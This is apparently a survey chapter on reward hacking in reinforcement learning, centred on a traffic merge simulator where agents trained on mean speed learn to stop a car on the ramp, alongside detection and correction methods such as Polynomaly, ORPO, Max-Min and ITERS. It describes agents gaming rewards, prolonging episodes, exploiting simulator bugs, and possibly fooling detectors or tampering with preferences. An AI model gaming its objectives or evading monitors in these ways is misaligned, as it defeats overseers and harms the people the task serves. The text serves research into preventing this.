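where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed and s the gap to the vehicle in front. The desired gap s* grows with speed and with how quickly the driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead. On an empty road the last term disappears, so the driver accelerates to v₀. If the gap is smaller than s*, the driver brakes. Behind a stopped car on a single lane, these drivers wait for as long as it stays there, whereas real people would eventually look for a way round.

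The agent receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the vehicles directly in front of and behind that car. It responds with an acceleration for each controlled car. Pan and colleagues used two roads. On one, a ramp joins a highway. The other is a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one, so researchers can also use it to test penalties for changing lanes.

*Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) describes a merge road based on a Flow benchmark. The highway runs for 600 metres before the merge and 100 metres after it, and the ramp is 200 metres long. Each hour, 2,000 vehicles are set to enter on the highway and 200 on the ramp. With only human drivers, traffic averages 7.3 m/s, because merging vehicles make others brake and the braking spreads backwards in waves. A controlled car can help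 by slowing gently before the ramp to open a gap, so that the vehicles behind it don't have to brake hard.

### How a stopped car raises the mean speed

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reuses the merge environment and lists its rewards. The true reward has terms for commute time, acceleration and the gaps between vehicles, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The proxy has the same weights and differs only in replacing commute time with mean speed.

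Suppose there are ten cars and merging slows them all to 17 m/s, so the mean speed is 17 m/s. If one car stops on the ramp instead and the other nine drive at 20 m/s, the mean is 9 × 20 / 10 = 18 m/s. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the stopped car never arrives.

The table adds two slower kinds of traffic and the commute times. It assumes that every car has 700 metres to travel and that the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds, with the stopped car still waiting.

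| Traffic | Mean speed | Mean commute time |
|---|---|---|
| All ten cars at 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 70 s |
| All ten cars at 14 m/s | 14 m/s | 50 s |
| All ten cars at 17 m/s | 17 m/s | 41 s |
| Nine cars at 20 m/s, one stopped | 18 m/s | At least 131 s |

In the first three rows, faster traffic always means shorter commutes, so a designer who had seen only ordinary driving would have good reason to trust mean speed. The last row breaks the pattern because a stopped car affects the two measures differently. If one car out of ten stops, it can lower the mean speed by at most a tenth, however long it waits, but its commute time has no upper limit.

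The exploit also depends on the amount of traffic, much as circling in CoastRunners depended on the position of the targets. With ten cars, blocking the ramp gives less reward than merging once a second car is stuck, because the mean speed falls to 16 m/s, compared with 17 m/s for merging. With 40 cars, up to five can be stuck before the mean speed falls to 17 m/s. The exploit therefore yields more reward when the highway is busy and the ramp is quiet.

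### Nine faulty rewards in four environments

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies, four of them in traffic. In a second environment, the agent sets the level of COVID-19 restrictions for a simulated population, and the true reward balances health, economic and political costs. In a third, it doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the true reward is based on the expected cost to the patient. The fourth is the Atari game River Raid, in which the agent flies a plane and should score points while moving smoothly.

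The table shows what happened as they increased the size of the network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
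| COVID-19 | Weight on health too small | No | No |
| COVID-19 | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |
| River Raid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| River Raid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |

For four of the nine faults, harm did not increase with network size. A flawed proxy can still reward behaviour close to what was intended. In traffic, for example, harsh acceleration and braking also cause congestion, so an agent that minimizes commute time may drive smoothly even if the penalty for acceleration is too small.

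Training on the glucose proxy lowered the true reward without a phase transition, so gaming can also grow gradually. Pan and colleagues sorted the nine faults into three types and used the trained policies to test detectors for abnormal behaviour.

They also varied optimization power in three other ways, each in one environment:

- **Training time, in River Raid.** With too little weight on smooth movement, the proxy and true rewards at first rose together. Further training then lowered the true reward, although increasing the size of the network had not exposed this fault.
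- **Action resolution, in traffic.** Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly constant.
- **Observation quality, in the COVID-19 simulation.** More testing of the population gave the agent better information about infections. The true reward fell slightly, with no clear change in the proxy reward.

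The proxy and true rewards were mostly positively correlated, so a positive correlation is not enough to show that a proxy is safe. Laidlaw and colleagues later found the same in the merge environment. In traffic produced by a policy that imitates human driving, higher mean speed was correlated with shorter commutes. When they optimized mean speed, the agent created situations that human drivers almost never do, such as a car waiting indefinitely on a ramp, and the correlation no longer held.

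### Other evidence that mean speed can be gamed

Cui and colleagues published a related exploit on the Flow merge road in May 2021, before Pan and colleagues presented their experiment at a workshop later that year. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, a single policy controlled up to five cars at once. The controlled cars made up a tenth of the highway traffic, and all the cars on the ramp had human drivers.

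They trained this policy on three rewards: mean speed, outflow (the number of vehicles that leave the road) and the standard reward of the Flow benchmark. The Flow reward encourages all vehicles to drive close to a desired speed and penalizes controlled cars for following too closely.

| Reward | Vehicles entering per hour | Vehicles leaving per hour | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 1,725 | 1,558 | 7.3 m/s |
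| Flow benchmark | 1,769 | 1,725 | 19.0 m/s |
| Mean speed | 1,408 | 1,379 | 19.3 m/s |
| Outflow | 1,865 | 1,804 | 16.2 m/s |

The policy trained on mean speed produced the fastest traffic, but 11 percent fewer vehicles got through than with human drivers. Nearly 800 of the 2,200 vehicles due each hour did not enter the road. Cui and colleagues explain that a controlled car can slow down just after entering and keep others from following it. The simulator does not count the speed of vehicles that have yet to enter.

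The benchmark reward also depends mainly on speed, but training on it increased the number of vehicles getting through. The mean-speed policy was only 0.4 m/s faster and let 345 fewer vehicles through per hour. A small difference between two speed-based rewards, or between two training runs, was therefore enough to determine whether a policy improved traffic flow or exploited its reward.

In another experiment, Cui and colleagues let each controlled car act on its own observations and rewarded it with the mean speed of all traffic for as long as it stayed on the road. A controlled car eventually stopped to let merging vehicles pass at full speed. Only 271 vehicles per hour got through, about 17 percent of the figure for human drivers, and the mean speed was 1.5 m/s.

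A car could collect a high total reward in slow traffic because it was rewarded at every step until it left the road. If each step earns the mean speed in m/s and there are two steps per second, a car that covers the 700 metres at the same speed as the surrounding traffic collects 1,400 in total, whatever that speed is. A car that stays on the road for a full episode of 2,000 steps at a mean of 1.54 m/s collects about 3,080, more than twice as much. The exploit here was therefore to prolong the episode, as with DeepRacer rewards given at every step. When Cui and colleagues added a bonus for leaving the road, the outflow rose to 1,745 vehicles per hour.

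An agent can earn a low true reward because it learned poorly, even if it did not game a proxy. Cui and colleagues trained a policy from scratch to maximise outflow on a simulated stretch of the I-696 highway in Michigan, about ten kilometres long. Only 367 vehicles per hour got through, compared with 937 for human drivers. The reward matched the goal, so the problem was poor learning. A study of gaming therefore needs to show that an agent trained on the true reward does well in the same environment.

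Laidlaw and colleagues made that comparison in the merge environment. They trained five agents on mean speed, each from a different random starting point.

| Policy | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | −2.28 | 0.00 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | 0.11 |
| Trained on mean speed | −57.38 | 3.53 |

Training on mean speed made the result about 25 times worse than human-like driving. The spread across the five agents was small, and even one that drove like a human would have made it much larger, so all five did badly. The agents began as imitations of human driving, so training moved them from a reasonable policy to the exploit.

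These results confirm that training on mean speed can reliably lead to a blocked ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues used only one network size, four layers of 512 units, so the results do not confirm that only large networks block the ramp. The team also tuned the training so that gaming would occur. This was sensible for testing remedies, but it means that the rate of five out of five does not show how often gaming would occur without that tuning.

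### Is the change really sudden?

Pan and colleagues describe phase transitions as "capability thresholds" and warn that these transitions make AI systems harder to monitor. They claim both that behaviour changes abruptly and that capability causes the change.

Testing the first part requires repeated runs. Laidlaw and colleagues varied a penalty for departing from human-like driving, which is another limit on the agent, but did not vary network size. The table shows the results of five runs at each of three neighbouring settings of the penalty.

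| Strength of the penalty | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |

The median jumps between the first two settings, which looks like a phase transition, but results varied widely among the five runs at the middle setting. The agent drove well in at least three of them, and the standard deviation is about as large as one would expect if it blocked the ramp in the other two. Near the threshold, the random starting point apparently determined whether the agent found the exploit.

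If network size works the same way, the chance of gaming may rise gradually even though each agent either blocks the ramp or does not. One run per size could then show a sharp jump by luck, and so could a median. Reporting the share of runs in which the agent games the reward at each size would avoid this. Intermediate outcomes also occur. With a slightly different penalty, one setting had a median of −42.24 and a standard deviation of 22.01.

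For each reward, Cui and colleagues trained three policies, kept the one with the highest return and tested it in 100 simulations. The narrow error margins in their results therefore reflect random differences in traffic, not differences between training runs. Choosing by return may also favour the policy that games its reward most successfully.

An experiment also cannot locate a threshold more precisely than the gap between two neighbouring network sizes. If each network is ten times as large as the last, a gradual change over a tenfold increase will look sudden. Covering a 10,000-fold range by doubling takes 15 sizes, or 75 training runs for a single proxy with five runs at each size. Each run by Laidlaw and colleagues used about 10 million simulated steps, so the whole test would need about 750 million.

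How sharply the true reward falls also depends on how the researcher measures it. In the ten-car example, blocking the ramp more than triples the mean commute time, but the share of cars that arrive falls only from 100 to 90 percent. Doubling the length of the simulation would raise the mean commute to about 230 seconds even if the agent behaved the same way. The change from merging to stopping is still real on either measure.

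In the COVID-19 environment, whether the behaviour counts as a failure depends on the choice of true reward. The larger policy imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the later level of restrictions low. It scored badly because the true reward includes the political cost of strict rules when the public sees few signs of infection. In Liu and colleagues' version, this cost has the same weight as infections. Someone who cared less about political cost might prefer the larger policy.

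In the glucose environment, Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues did the opposite. Both found that optimizing the proxy reduced the true reward. The definition by Skalse and colleagues allows either choice because it treats the two reward functions alike. The finding that the two goals conflict is therefore more secure than any judgement about which agent misbehaved. Blocking a ramp is easier to judge because hardly anyone would want a car to do it.

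### Does network size measure capability?

The second part of the claim is that more capable agents game their rewards more. A larger network can represent more policies, but it may also learn faster or slower with the same training settings. Stopping on the ramp does not obviously require a large network, since the agent only has to brake in one part of the road. Small networks may have been unable to represent the exploit, or they may not have found it in the time available. Training them for much longer would help distinguish these explanations.

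The tests of action resolution and observation quality only partly support the claim. If capability means skill at earning the proxy reward, a more capable agent should earn more of it, but in both tests the proxy reward barely changed while the true reward fell. Finer actions and better information seem to have led the agents to different policies with about the same proxy score, as in the boat-race gridworld, where laps and stepping back and forth earned equal reward. The test of training time fits the claim better, because the proxy reward rose as the true reward fell. But Pan and colleagues ran that test in River Raid, so it does not show that longer training leads to a blocked ramp.

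Later work with these environments has mostly tested ways to prevent gaming. In 2026, Liu and colleagues trained five agents per method to compare these remedies rather than network sizes. The merge exploit is now well supported, but the evidence for a size threshold still comes mainly from the original experiment.

Recent results from language models are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that gaming grew at a comparable rate in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, though these sizes span a much narrower range than those in the traffic experiment. *SimHack* (2026) uses data from reference runs to predict when gaming will begin in models of other sizes.

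## Detecting and preventing specification gaming in the traffic simulator

Several research groups have tried remedies on the exploits that Pan and colleagues published. Pan's group began with detection, because a city that lets an agent control traffic may rarely or never be able to measure the true reward.

### Flagging bad policies

Pan and colleagues' benchmark, Polynomaly, supplies a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable, though not optimal. A detector must use it to judge whether other policies are acceptable or problematic. The researchers trained the other policies on five faulty rewards, using networks of different sizes. One author labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and the benchmark leaves out ambiguous cases.

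The detectors compare what two policies would do in the same situation. Every ten steps of a traffic simulation, a detector looks up how likely the unknown policy is to choose each acceleration, and how likely the trusted policy would be to choose it there. It then computes a distance between the two distributions. One such measure is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

½ Σ (√p − √q)²,

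where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to the same action. The distance is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. If the only actions are braking and accelerating, and one policy brakes with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, the distance is 0.4. The other measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with the average of the two.

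A policy's suspicion score is the mean or the range of these distances over the simulation. The table shows how often a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing would give 50 percent.

| Faulty reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge: wrong weight | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
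| Merge: speed counts only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge: mean speed replaces commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: wrong weight | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19: no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60 percent on at least one task. Both detectors that average the distance do little better than guessing on the reward that leads to the blocked ramp. One likely reason is that the distance measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not how harmful it is. A policy that merges more smoothly than the trusted one also chooses different accelerations, so its distance can be large too.

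The benchmark is also small. The best result, 88.9 percent, comes from nine problematic and three acceptable policies. These form 27 pairs, and the detector ranked 24 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. On the first task, all three detectors score 0.824, but a detector that flagged all ten policies would get the same score.

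The labels on that task are also questionable. The task's fault is presumably the small penalty for acceleration, and with that fault the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. The author still labelled seven of the ten policies problematic, because the labels depend on how the policies compare with one another. Labels from a second person would have shown how much the labelling depends on individual judgement.

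Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective, so that the agent learns to avoid whatever the detector flags. They warn that the agent could then learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, so the detector would have to be hard to fool.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the agent with a known policy, but during training. They use the base policy from their definition of reward hacking. An agent must earn at least as much true reward as this policy, which in traffic imitates human driving.

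A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The base policy's occupancy measure is μ₀, and the agent's is μ. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over state-action pairs drawn from μ₀, and r must be greater than zero.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward would do badly, but nobody would call that reward a proxy. The definition also allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches, which is where an agent is likely to find exploits.

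Let P be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and G its gain in true reward. Both are in standard deviations of the reward in question under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)], where χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent's visits have moved from those of the base policy. The proof splits the proxy reward into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. Moving the visits from μ₀ to μ can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

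Suppose that r is 0.6 and that the agent differs from the base policy only in how long it waits on the ramp. If human-like drivers spend 0.1 percent of their time waiting there and the agent spends 0.2 percent, a proxy gain of more than 0.03 standard deviations guarantees an improvement in true reward. If the agent spends 10 percent of its time there, χ² is about 9.8 and the proxy gain has to exceed 2.5 standard deviations for the same guarantee. If human-like drivers never waited there but the agent did, χ² would be infinite and no proxy gain would guarantee an improvement.

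The training objective follows from the bound. The agent maximizes its proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward multiplied by √(1 − r²), so the penalty is zero when the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward (r = 1).

An agent that copies the base policy has a bound of zero, so maximizing the bound exactly could never lead to reward hacking, but it may not lead to improvement either. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero.

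### Penalizing visits instead of actions

A simpler penalty would compare action probabilities, as the Polynomaly detectors do. Developers commonly use this kind of penalty when they train language models on human feedback. In driving, however, a small change in action probabilities can have large effects later.

Suppose a human-like driver stopped on the ramp starts moving again with probability 0.1 at each step, so it waits ten steps on average. An agent that starts with probability 0.01 waits 100 steps on average. The Hellinger distance between their action probabilities is only about 0.02, but the agent spends ten times as long on the ramp. A penalty on visits includes this extra time directly.

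Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a guarantee like theirs. No matter how the designer scales such a penalty, some environment has a policy that scores higher than the base policy on the penalized objective but lower on the true reward.

They also compare χ² with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual choice for language models. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's visits to the base policy's, whereas χ² grows with the ratio itself. If the agent visits a situation 100 times as often as the base policy does, the main term is 4.6 in KL and 100 in χ².

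A continuous simulator has too many states to count visits to each one, so the training algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's steps from those of the base policy. ORPO uses the discriminator's output to estimate the ratio of the agent's visits to the base policy's, and lowers the reward for steps where this ratio is high.

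Laidlaw and colleagues tested six penalties on the merge road, with five training runs at each strength. The table gives the median true reward in thousands at each penalty's best strength, with the standard deviation in brackets. For comparison, the base policy scored −2.28 and agents trained on the true reward scored −0.93.

| Penalty on | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | −1.29 (0.10) | −1.33 (0.05) |
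| States visited | −2.18 (0.38) | −1.34 (22.6) |
| States and actions visited | −1.15 (0.05) | −1.25 (0.06) |

All six medians are better than the base policy. The best penalty closed 84 percent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. Even the KL penalty on action probabilities closed 70 percent, so the theoretical weakness of action penalties mattered little on this road. The KL penalty on states was less reliable, with a standard deviation roughly consistent with one run in five still blocking the ramp.

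The type of penalty mattered much more in the glucose environment, where the base policy scored −72.6 thousand, the two action penalties did slightly worse, and the χ² penalty on states and actions reached −47.6 thousand. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the action probabilities, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength. A designer who cannot measure the true reward could not tune the penalty this way, and if the penalty is too weak, the agent can block the ramp again.

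### Training against the worst plausible reward

The Max-Min method, which Liu and colleagues proposed in April 2026, uses the same definition differently. Many reward functions have a correlation of r with the proxy, and any of them could be the true reward. The method trains the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of these functions gives it the lowest reward.

For a given policy, they derive an exact formula for the worst case. In the notation above, the smallest possible gain in true reward is

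r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

With r = 0.6, P = 1 and χ² = 4, the smallest possible gain is −0.79, while the earlier bound gives −1. The new formula is tighter, but it does not certify any additional policies as improvements, because both expressions are positive exactly when P is greater than √((1 − r²) × χ²). They differ in how much improvement they guarantee and in how they rank policies.

Liu and colleagues also found that the original ORPO code barely trained its discriminator. In traffic, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4, the value for random guessing, but fell below 0.2 with much longer training. The original penalty must still have had some effect, since agents trained without it blocked the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator in the glucose environment and found its estimates accurate.

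The next table compares the methods in the traffic simulator, assuming a correlation of 0.3. The worst-case figures are gains over the base policy, measured in standard deviations, and exclude situations the base policy never encounters. The true returns are on a different scale from those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Policy | True return | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | 0 |
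| ORPO | −666 | −19,600 |
| ORPO with a well-trained discriminator | −799 | −13,500 |
| Max-Min | −750 | −268 |
| Linear Max-Min | −675 | −11,900 |

Max-Min trains for the best worst case and had by far the best one, but ORPO earned more true reward. No method produced a policy that was guaranteed to improve on the base policy. Max-Min's true return was 12.7 standard deviations above the base policy's, but its guarantee allowed for a loss of 268. In this experiment, the formula worked as a training objective but gave almost no assurance about the result.

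A fairer test of robustness uses many plausible rewards instead of one true reward or the worst case. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations, and Max-Min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Max-Min takes longer to train, about ten hours in traffic compared with five for the original ORPO, mostly because of the discriminator.

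Linear Max-Min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles. This excludes many implausible rewards and shows the designer which weights would hurt the policy most. With the proxy's three features, the policy's worst-case gain over the base policy was 0.20, so it did better under every reward in the set. When Liu and colleagues replaced speed with commute time in the evaluation, the worst case fell to −0.12. A designer who had overlooked commute time, the feature missing from this proxy, would have been wrongly reassured by the first result.

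### Finding a base policy and a correlation

All the methods so far need a policy that already behaves acceptably. One was easy to get for the merge road because a good model of human driving already existed. For the tomato-watering gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the base policy on the true reward and then made 10 percent of its actions random. Training on the true reward would be impossible in a task where nobody can compute it. Pan and colleagues used small and medium-sized networks as trusted policies because these had achieved reasonable true reward in their experiments. In a new task, nobody would know in advance which sizes are safe.

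A cautious base policy can also rule out good behaviour. If the base policy of the F1TENTH car that learned to drift had never skidded, the χ² penalty for drifting would have been infinite in theory and very large in practice, where ORPO caps it. The guarantee is most useful when the base policy is already close to optimal, because a policy with a positive bound is then close to optimal too.

The correlation is harder to obtain. On the merge road, even its sign depends on how it is measured. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation across individual steps of human-like driving, while Pan and colleagues found a negative one for the same fault across whole simulation runs of policies trained on the proxy. If the correlation under the base policy were negative, mean speed would not count as a proxy and neither guarantee would apply.

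Max-Min is sensitive to the assumed correlation. The table shows its true return in traffic at each assumed correlation, and ORPO's at the corresponding penalty strength. The base policy's return is −1,004.

| Assumed correlation | Max-Min | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −1,064 |
| 0.2 | −1,313 | −776 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −689 |
| 0.4 | −733 | −1,109 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −673 |
| 0.6 | −1,323 | −768 |
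| 0.7 | −1,399 | −817 |
| 0.8 | −1,359 | −782 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −670 |

Max-Min beats the base policy at only two of the nine values. At the other seven, its policies count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, though they lose far less than a policy that blocks the ramp. ORPO beats the base policy at seven values, but its results vary erratically. Between 0.3 and 0.4, its penalty changes by about 4 percent, yet its return falls by 420 points. The reported standard deviations are only 1 to 2 points, so they do not explain the drop.

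Liu and colleagues chose the value with the best worst-case result, a method that doesn't require access to the true reward. In traffic, this led them to 0.3, one of the two good settings. They acknowledge that the choice lacks a firm basis, partly because it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when the correlation is unknown. A higher assumed correlation also excludes more of the harmful rewards, so worst-case results at different values are not strictly comparable.

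They suggest estimating the correlation by having someone score a sample of the base policy's steps on the true reward. With 50 independent steps and a measured correlation of 0.4, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.61, which includes both good and bad settings for Max-Min. With 1,000 steps, it narrows to between 0.35 and 0.45. Consecutive steps of one drive are not independent, so a real sample would have to be larger to give the same precision.

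### Correcting the reward with human feedback

A person who can recognize bad driving could instead correct the reward during training, without a base policy or a known correlation. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, developed a method for this called ITERS. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent trains for a fixed period on the current reward.
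2. The person watches its ten highest-scoring episodes, marks short stretches of unwanted behaviour and explains what is wrong with them, for example by pointing to a feature such as speed.
3. The software generates 10,000 similar stretches for each marked one. It keeps what the explanation mentions and randomizes the rest.
4. A neural network learns from these examples to predict how often the person has marked such behaviour. In the next round the agent receives a penalty based on the prediction, multiplied by a weight λ.

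Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty is meant to change which policy is best.

The driving task uses highway-env, a simpler simulator than Flow. The agent drives on a four-lane highway and earns reward for avoiding other vehicles and keeping to a safe speed. The reward doesn't penalize lane changes, similar to one of Pan and colleagues' traffic proxies, which penalized them too little. A program replaced the person and marked every five-step stretch with more than two lane changes.

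With λ = 2, the agent eventually changed lanes about as rarely as one trained on the true reward. With λ = 0.5 or 1, it still changed lanes too often after 50 rounds. The successful runs used 123 marked stretches on average, compared with three in a small gridworld and about four in a stock-management task. Gajcin and colleagues attribute the difference to the many ways a car can change lanes too often.

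The fault in the driving reward was so mild that agents trained on the faulty and true rewards differed little in overall performance, so Gajcin and colleagues plotted lane changes instead. They also tried different weights by hand and judged the results against an agent trained on the true reward, which a real user would not have. Real people might mark less consistently than the program did, and no user study had yet tested the method.

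Nobody has reported trying ITERS on the blocked ramp. The person would probably see the exploit, because the software shows the episodes that score highest on the current reward, but marking it would be harder. In the highway task a marked stretch lasts at most five steps, which is too short to distinguish a car that blocks the ramp forever from one waiting for a gap. A penalty learned from such stretches would discourage both behaviors, so the person would need to mark much longer ones.

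## How the exploits have been classified

The right fix for an exploit depends on what went wrong. One simulated walker exploited a fault in the simulator's physics by hooking its legs together and sliding, so an extra penalty for careless steps would have done little to stop it. Researchers have sorted exploits by their cause, by how the proxy breaks down, by the kind of error in the reward, and by what the designer has to fix.

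### Sorting by cause

Victoria Krakovna started the public list that includes the Lego robot and the Roomba in April 2018, with 30 examples. She accepts only behaviour that is clearly a hack and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues discussed the possible causes of such behaviour:

- **Badly designed reward shaping.** Rewards meant to help the agent learn change which behaviour is best.
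- **An incomplete description of the outcome.** The block-stacking reward did not require the red block to be upright or lined up with the blue one.
- **Faulty human feedback.** People misjudge what they see, or a reward model trained on their judgements generalizes badly.
- **Simulator bugs.** The agent exploits physics that the real world does not have.
- **Reward tampering.** The agent changes the reward itself, or the preferences of the people it serves.

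Krakovna and colleagues regard a simulator bug as one example of a wrong assumption about the world, so the problem can also occur outside simulators. The designers of a system that directs real traffic might assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes, and the system could exploit one. It could also tamper with its objective by nudging drivers to want destinations that are easier to reach.

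One exploit can have more than one cause. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the CoastRunners boat's circling to reward shaping, but OpenAI had trained the agent on the game's own score and added no shaping. The classification affects how a designer would fix the problem. A designer who regards the target points as shaping would make finishing the race the main reward and replace the points with a potential-based bonus, which would remove the incentive to circle. But if the designer regards the points as the main reward, they might keep them, and circling would still earn the most reward.

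### Sorting by how the proxy breaks down

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents four mechanisms by which this happens. Scott Garrabrant proposed them, and David Manheim helped write them up.

*Regressional* failure comes from selecting by an imperfect measurement. Suppose a team trains many cars and keeps the one with the fastest measured lap. If skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between cars, a car whose measured lap is two seconds faster than average is really only about one second faster.

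*Extremal* failure occurs when optimization leads to unusual situations in which the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. The highway merge is an example.

*Causal* failure occurs when the agent raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. The agent can do this with the bucket in the tomato-watering gridworld.

*Adversarial* failure requires someone with a different goal who exploits the proxy. If a racing league wants good drivers but ranks them by simulated lap time, a competitor who cares only about rank could tune a car to the simulator's quirks.

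Krakovna classifies most specification gaming as extremal and most tampering as causal. Among extremal cases, she separates those where an unintended behaviour earns more than the intended one, as in CoastRunners, from those where the intended behaviour earns the maximum but so do many others, as in the gridworld boat race. Even a tiny penalty for backing out of an arrow tile would fix the gridworld by breaking the tie, but a penalty for circling in CoastRunners would have to outweigh everything the boat gains by it.

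### Sorting by the error in the reward

Pan and colleagues sorted their nine faulty proxies by how each one differs from the true reward.

| Type | How the proxy differs | Traffic example | Proxies that lowered true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Same outcomes, wrong relative weights | Penalty for acceleration too small | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | A different measure of the same concept | Mean speed replaces commute time | 3 of 4 |
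| Scope | Measured over only part of the time or area | Speed counts only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

A misweighted reward can reverse the ranking of two ways of driving. Suppose harsh driving gets a penalty of 40 for the commute and 30 for acceleration, and smooth driving gets 50 and 10. With equal weights, smooth driving is better, with a total penalty of 60 against 70. If acceleration gets only a tenth of its proper weight, harsh driving appears better, with 43 against 51.

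A city that measured speed only on its highway would be making a scope error. Suppose 30 cars all drive at 20 m/s when the signals let everyone onto the highway. If the signals instead hold 10 cars back on side streets at 5 m/s, the other 20 can drive at 25 m/s. Holding cars back scores higher on the city's measure, 25 m/s against 20, although it lowers the mean speed of all the cars from 20 to 18.3 m/s.

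In the table, misweighting appears less dangerous than ontological errors, but this depends on how one labels a few cases. Pan and colleagues call the COVID-19 proxy that omits political cost ontological, but omitting a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the case could also count as misweighting. One of the three apparently harmless misweighting cases, River Raid, did lower the true reward after longer training. If both cases are relabeled, misweighting did harm in three of five cases and ontological errors in two of three.

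The three types also cover only flaws in the reward. In River Raid, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued. They earned a high reward for surviving without shooting. Changing the reward's weights or the area over which it was measured would not have fixed the bug.

### Flawed rewards and under-constrained environments

Dharna and colleagues make room for such bugs by separating faults in the reward from faults in the environment. Of their 26 accounts, four describe superhuman or otherwise surprising strategies in games, six concern large pretrained models and four concern AI in science. The remaining twelve form the chapter on reward hacking, which they divide equally:

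- In six cases the reward or score was flawed. The agent stayed within the intended mechanics but did well without achieving the goal, so the designer generally has to change what earns reward.
- In the other six the environment lacked a constraint. The objective may have been sound, but the agent met it through a bug or an omission, so the designer usually has to change the environment.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which agents control units in small battles, produced both kinds of exploit. The agents earned reward for damaging enemies, some of whom had shields that grew back. The agents let these shields recover and then attacked again instead of finishing the enemies off, much as the boat waited for its targets to reappear. In other experiments, agents moved their units out of the area where they could control them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, so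 the reward went up. The researchers stopped this by changing what happened at the boundary.

The exploited environment can also be a neural network. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained two networks to imitate the video game Doom, one to compress each picture and the other to predict what would come next. They trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation, where it scored well. In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from ever shooting, and it could extinguish fireballs as they started to form.

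Neither trick works in the real game. The controller had found situations that were rare or absent in the training data, where the network's predictions were wrong. It could also read the network's internal state, which made the errors easier to find. The fault was in the imitation, not the score, and penalizing particular movements would probably just have led the controller to other errors.

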